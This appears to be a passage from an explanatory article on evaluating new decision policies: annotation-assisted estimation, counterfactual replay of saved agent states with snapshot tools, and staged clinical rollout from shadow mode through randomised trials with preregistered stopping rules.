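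Xiang and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In an artificial clinical problem, buying annotations reduced the mean squared error by 20.58%, about as much as adding 26% more records would. The second test used real records from an online tutoring system, with rewards calculated partly from a model. The annotations were three language models' guesses of how long students would take to answer, and the method reduced the error by 10.77%. Most of that gain came from having the annotations at all, since a simple rule that always bought the guess with the most benefit per dollar reduced the error by 10.62%.

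The buyer also needs to know how biased each annotator is. When the researchers estimated this from small pilots, each with 20 real outcomes for every combination of state and action, the reductions were 19.13% and 8.47%. If the clinic had no untreated severe patients, it could not run such a pilot, and the guesses would enter the estimate uncorrected.

### Replaying decisions from a saved state

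An engineer can save the state of a computer just before a software agent acts, try one action, restore the state and try another, which hospitals can't do with patients. Doing so largely avoids Holland's Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, used replay to train an agent that answers questions by searching and reading documents. They restored the state from just before a decision, ran the chosen action and an alternative, and let the same fixed version of the agent finish both runs. The difference D between the final scores is a noisy measure of how much the decision contributed. They picked the alternative without using the chosen action or its result, because an alternative that depended on either could make a bad decision look good.

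Replaying every decision would be too expensive, so a model predicts each difference as d, and the program replays a decision with a recorded probability q. The estimate is

d, if the program does not replay the decision

d + (D − d)/q, if it does

For example, suppose d = 0.2, q = 25%, and the chosen action turns a wrong answer into a right one in half of all replays and otherwise changes nothing. The estimate is 0.2 without a replay, and either 3.4 or −0.6 with one. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average 0.5, the true contribution, but single corrections can be large.

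In an artificial environment where the researchers could calculate every decision's true contribution, this correction reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067. They then compared two agents with the same access to replays, only one of which was trained with the correction. That agent gave a right answer with complete evidence for 56.7% of questions in one test and 36.8% in another, compared with 52.5% and 33.0% for the other agent. The method took about twice as much computation as ordinary training on the same original runs. Replay also depends on accurate scoring of its outcomes. When 20% of the labels from the program that checks evidence were wrong, the score on the second test fell to 30.2%.

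Replay is valid only if the restored state is complete. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that saves the files and the matching conversation after every turn. Frequent saving is practical because the system stores only what changed and gives each new branch its own copy to write to. However, it restarts the machine from the saved files, so programs that were running have to start again. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves both files and running programs, because undoing file edits while leaving programs running puts the two out of step. An agent may also have changed data on another company's server. *Planarian* (2026) extends saving and restoring to such remote services, even those without these features.

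Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that somebody has already read. Meng and colleagues note that live services and irreversible actions need isolation or an emulator, and an emulator can have the same faults as any other simulator. To check the setup, engineers can replay the original action many times and see whether the results match those of the original runs. They should also take some starting points from runs of the new agent, since it may reach states that the old one never did.

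### From shadow predictions to a full trial

A new policy can go through several stages, each exposing more people to it than the last. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation and a silent trial before a randomised trial of a clinical system. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system makes predictions on live cases, but doctors don't see the predictions.

Companies with data from past A/B tests can screen policies before any of these stages. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, ranked candidate policies on such data and then ran them in a simulator. Policies that adapted to each case outperformed fixed ones only when the actions' effects differed between cases. The simulator used the same success rates that had generated the data, so Alves and colleagues describe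 it as a best case.

Suppose the clinic's model identifies a group of severely ill patients and predicts that 70% of them would recover with or without treatment, so the clinic is considering leaving the group untreated. Before each stage, the clinic records the model version, the definition of the group, the predictions, the analysis and the stopping rule in a dated document that nobody can alter. If the model changes, the clinic starts again from the first stage.

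| Stage | How patients receive treatment | Registered prediction | When to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow | Doctors decide as usual | 70% of treated patients in the group recover | The rate among 400 treated patients is below 65% or above 75% |
| Limited randomisation | A draw leaves 10% of consenting patients in the group untreated | 70% of untreated patients recover | Ten or fewer of the first 20 untreated patients recover, or a safety board finds serious harm |
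| Full trial | A draw leaves half of consenting patients untreated | Recovery without treatment is at most 10 points lower | Halfway through, untreated patients are doing worse by more than chance would produce once in 1,000 trials |

The shadow stage reveals faulty inputs, unexpected kinds of patient and poorly calibrated predictions for the actions doctors take. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, for example, a hospital hid an AI system's findings from radiologists, reviewed them later, and used the results to choose settings and prepare safety documents. If the clinic's prediction for treated patients is right, its stopping rule has only about a 3% chance of ending the project by mistake. But doctors still treat the patients whom only the new policy would leave untreated, so the shadow stage can't test the most important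 prediction, which is how those patients would do without treatment.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running silent trials, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports large differences in how researchers conduct them and what they measure. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* requires researchers to check for bias between patient groups and to test the system on deliberately difficult inputs before it moves to the next stage.

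Limited randomisation gives the first direct evidence on untreated patients, but 20 patients can reveal only a large error. If the true recovery rate were 50% instead of 70%, the rule would stop the project only 59% of the time. The full trial is meant to catch such errors. If the recovery rate is 70% in both arms, the trial needs about 330 patients per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point loss.

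The clinic also has to set the timing of its checks in advance. Researchers who test for a difference five times during a trial, each time at the usual 5% level, have about a 14% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. The table's strict rule for the halfway check barely adds to the risk of a false alarm.

On websites, Agarwal and colleagues' service uses the same randomised data to continuously estimate how a safe default policy would be doing. A company can then switch back to the default automatically if the new policy falls too far behind.

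If the new policy passes, the organisation should keep randomising a small share of decisions wherever that remains acceptable. Otherwise the new policy's log will have its own rare actions, and nobody will notice if changes in patients or treatments make the old choice better again.
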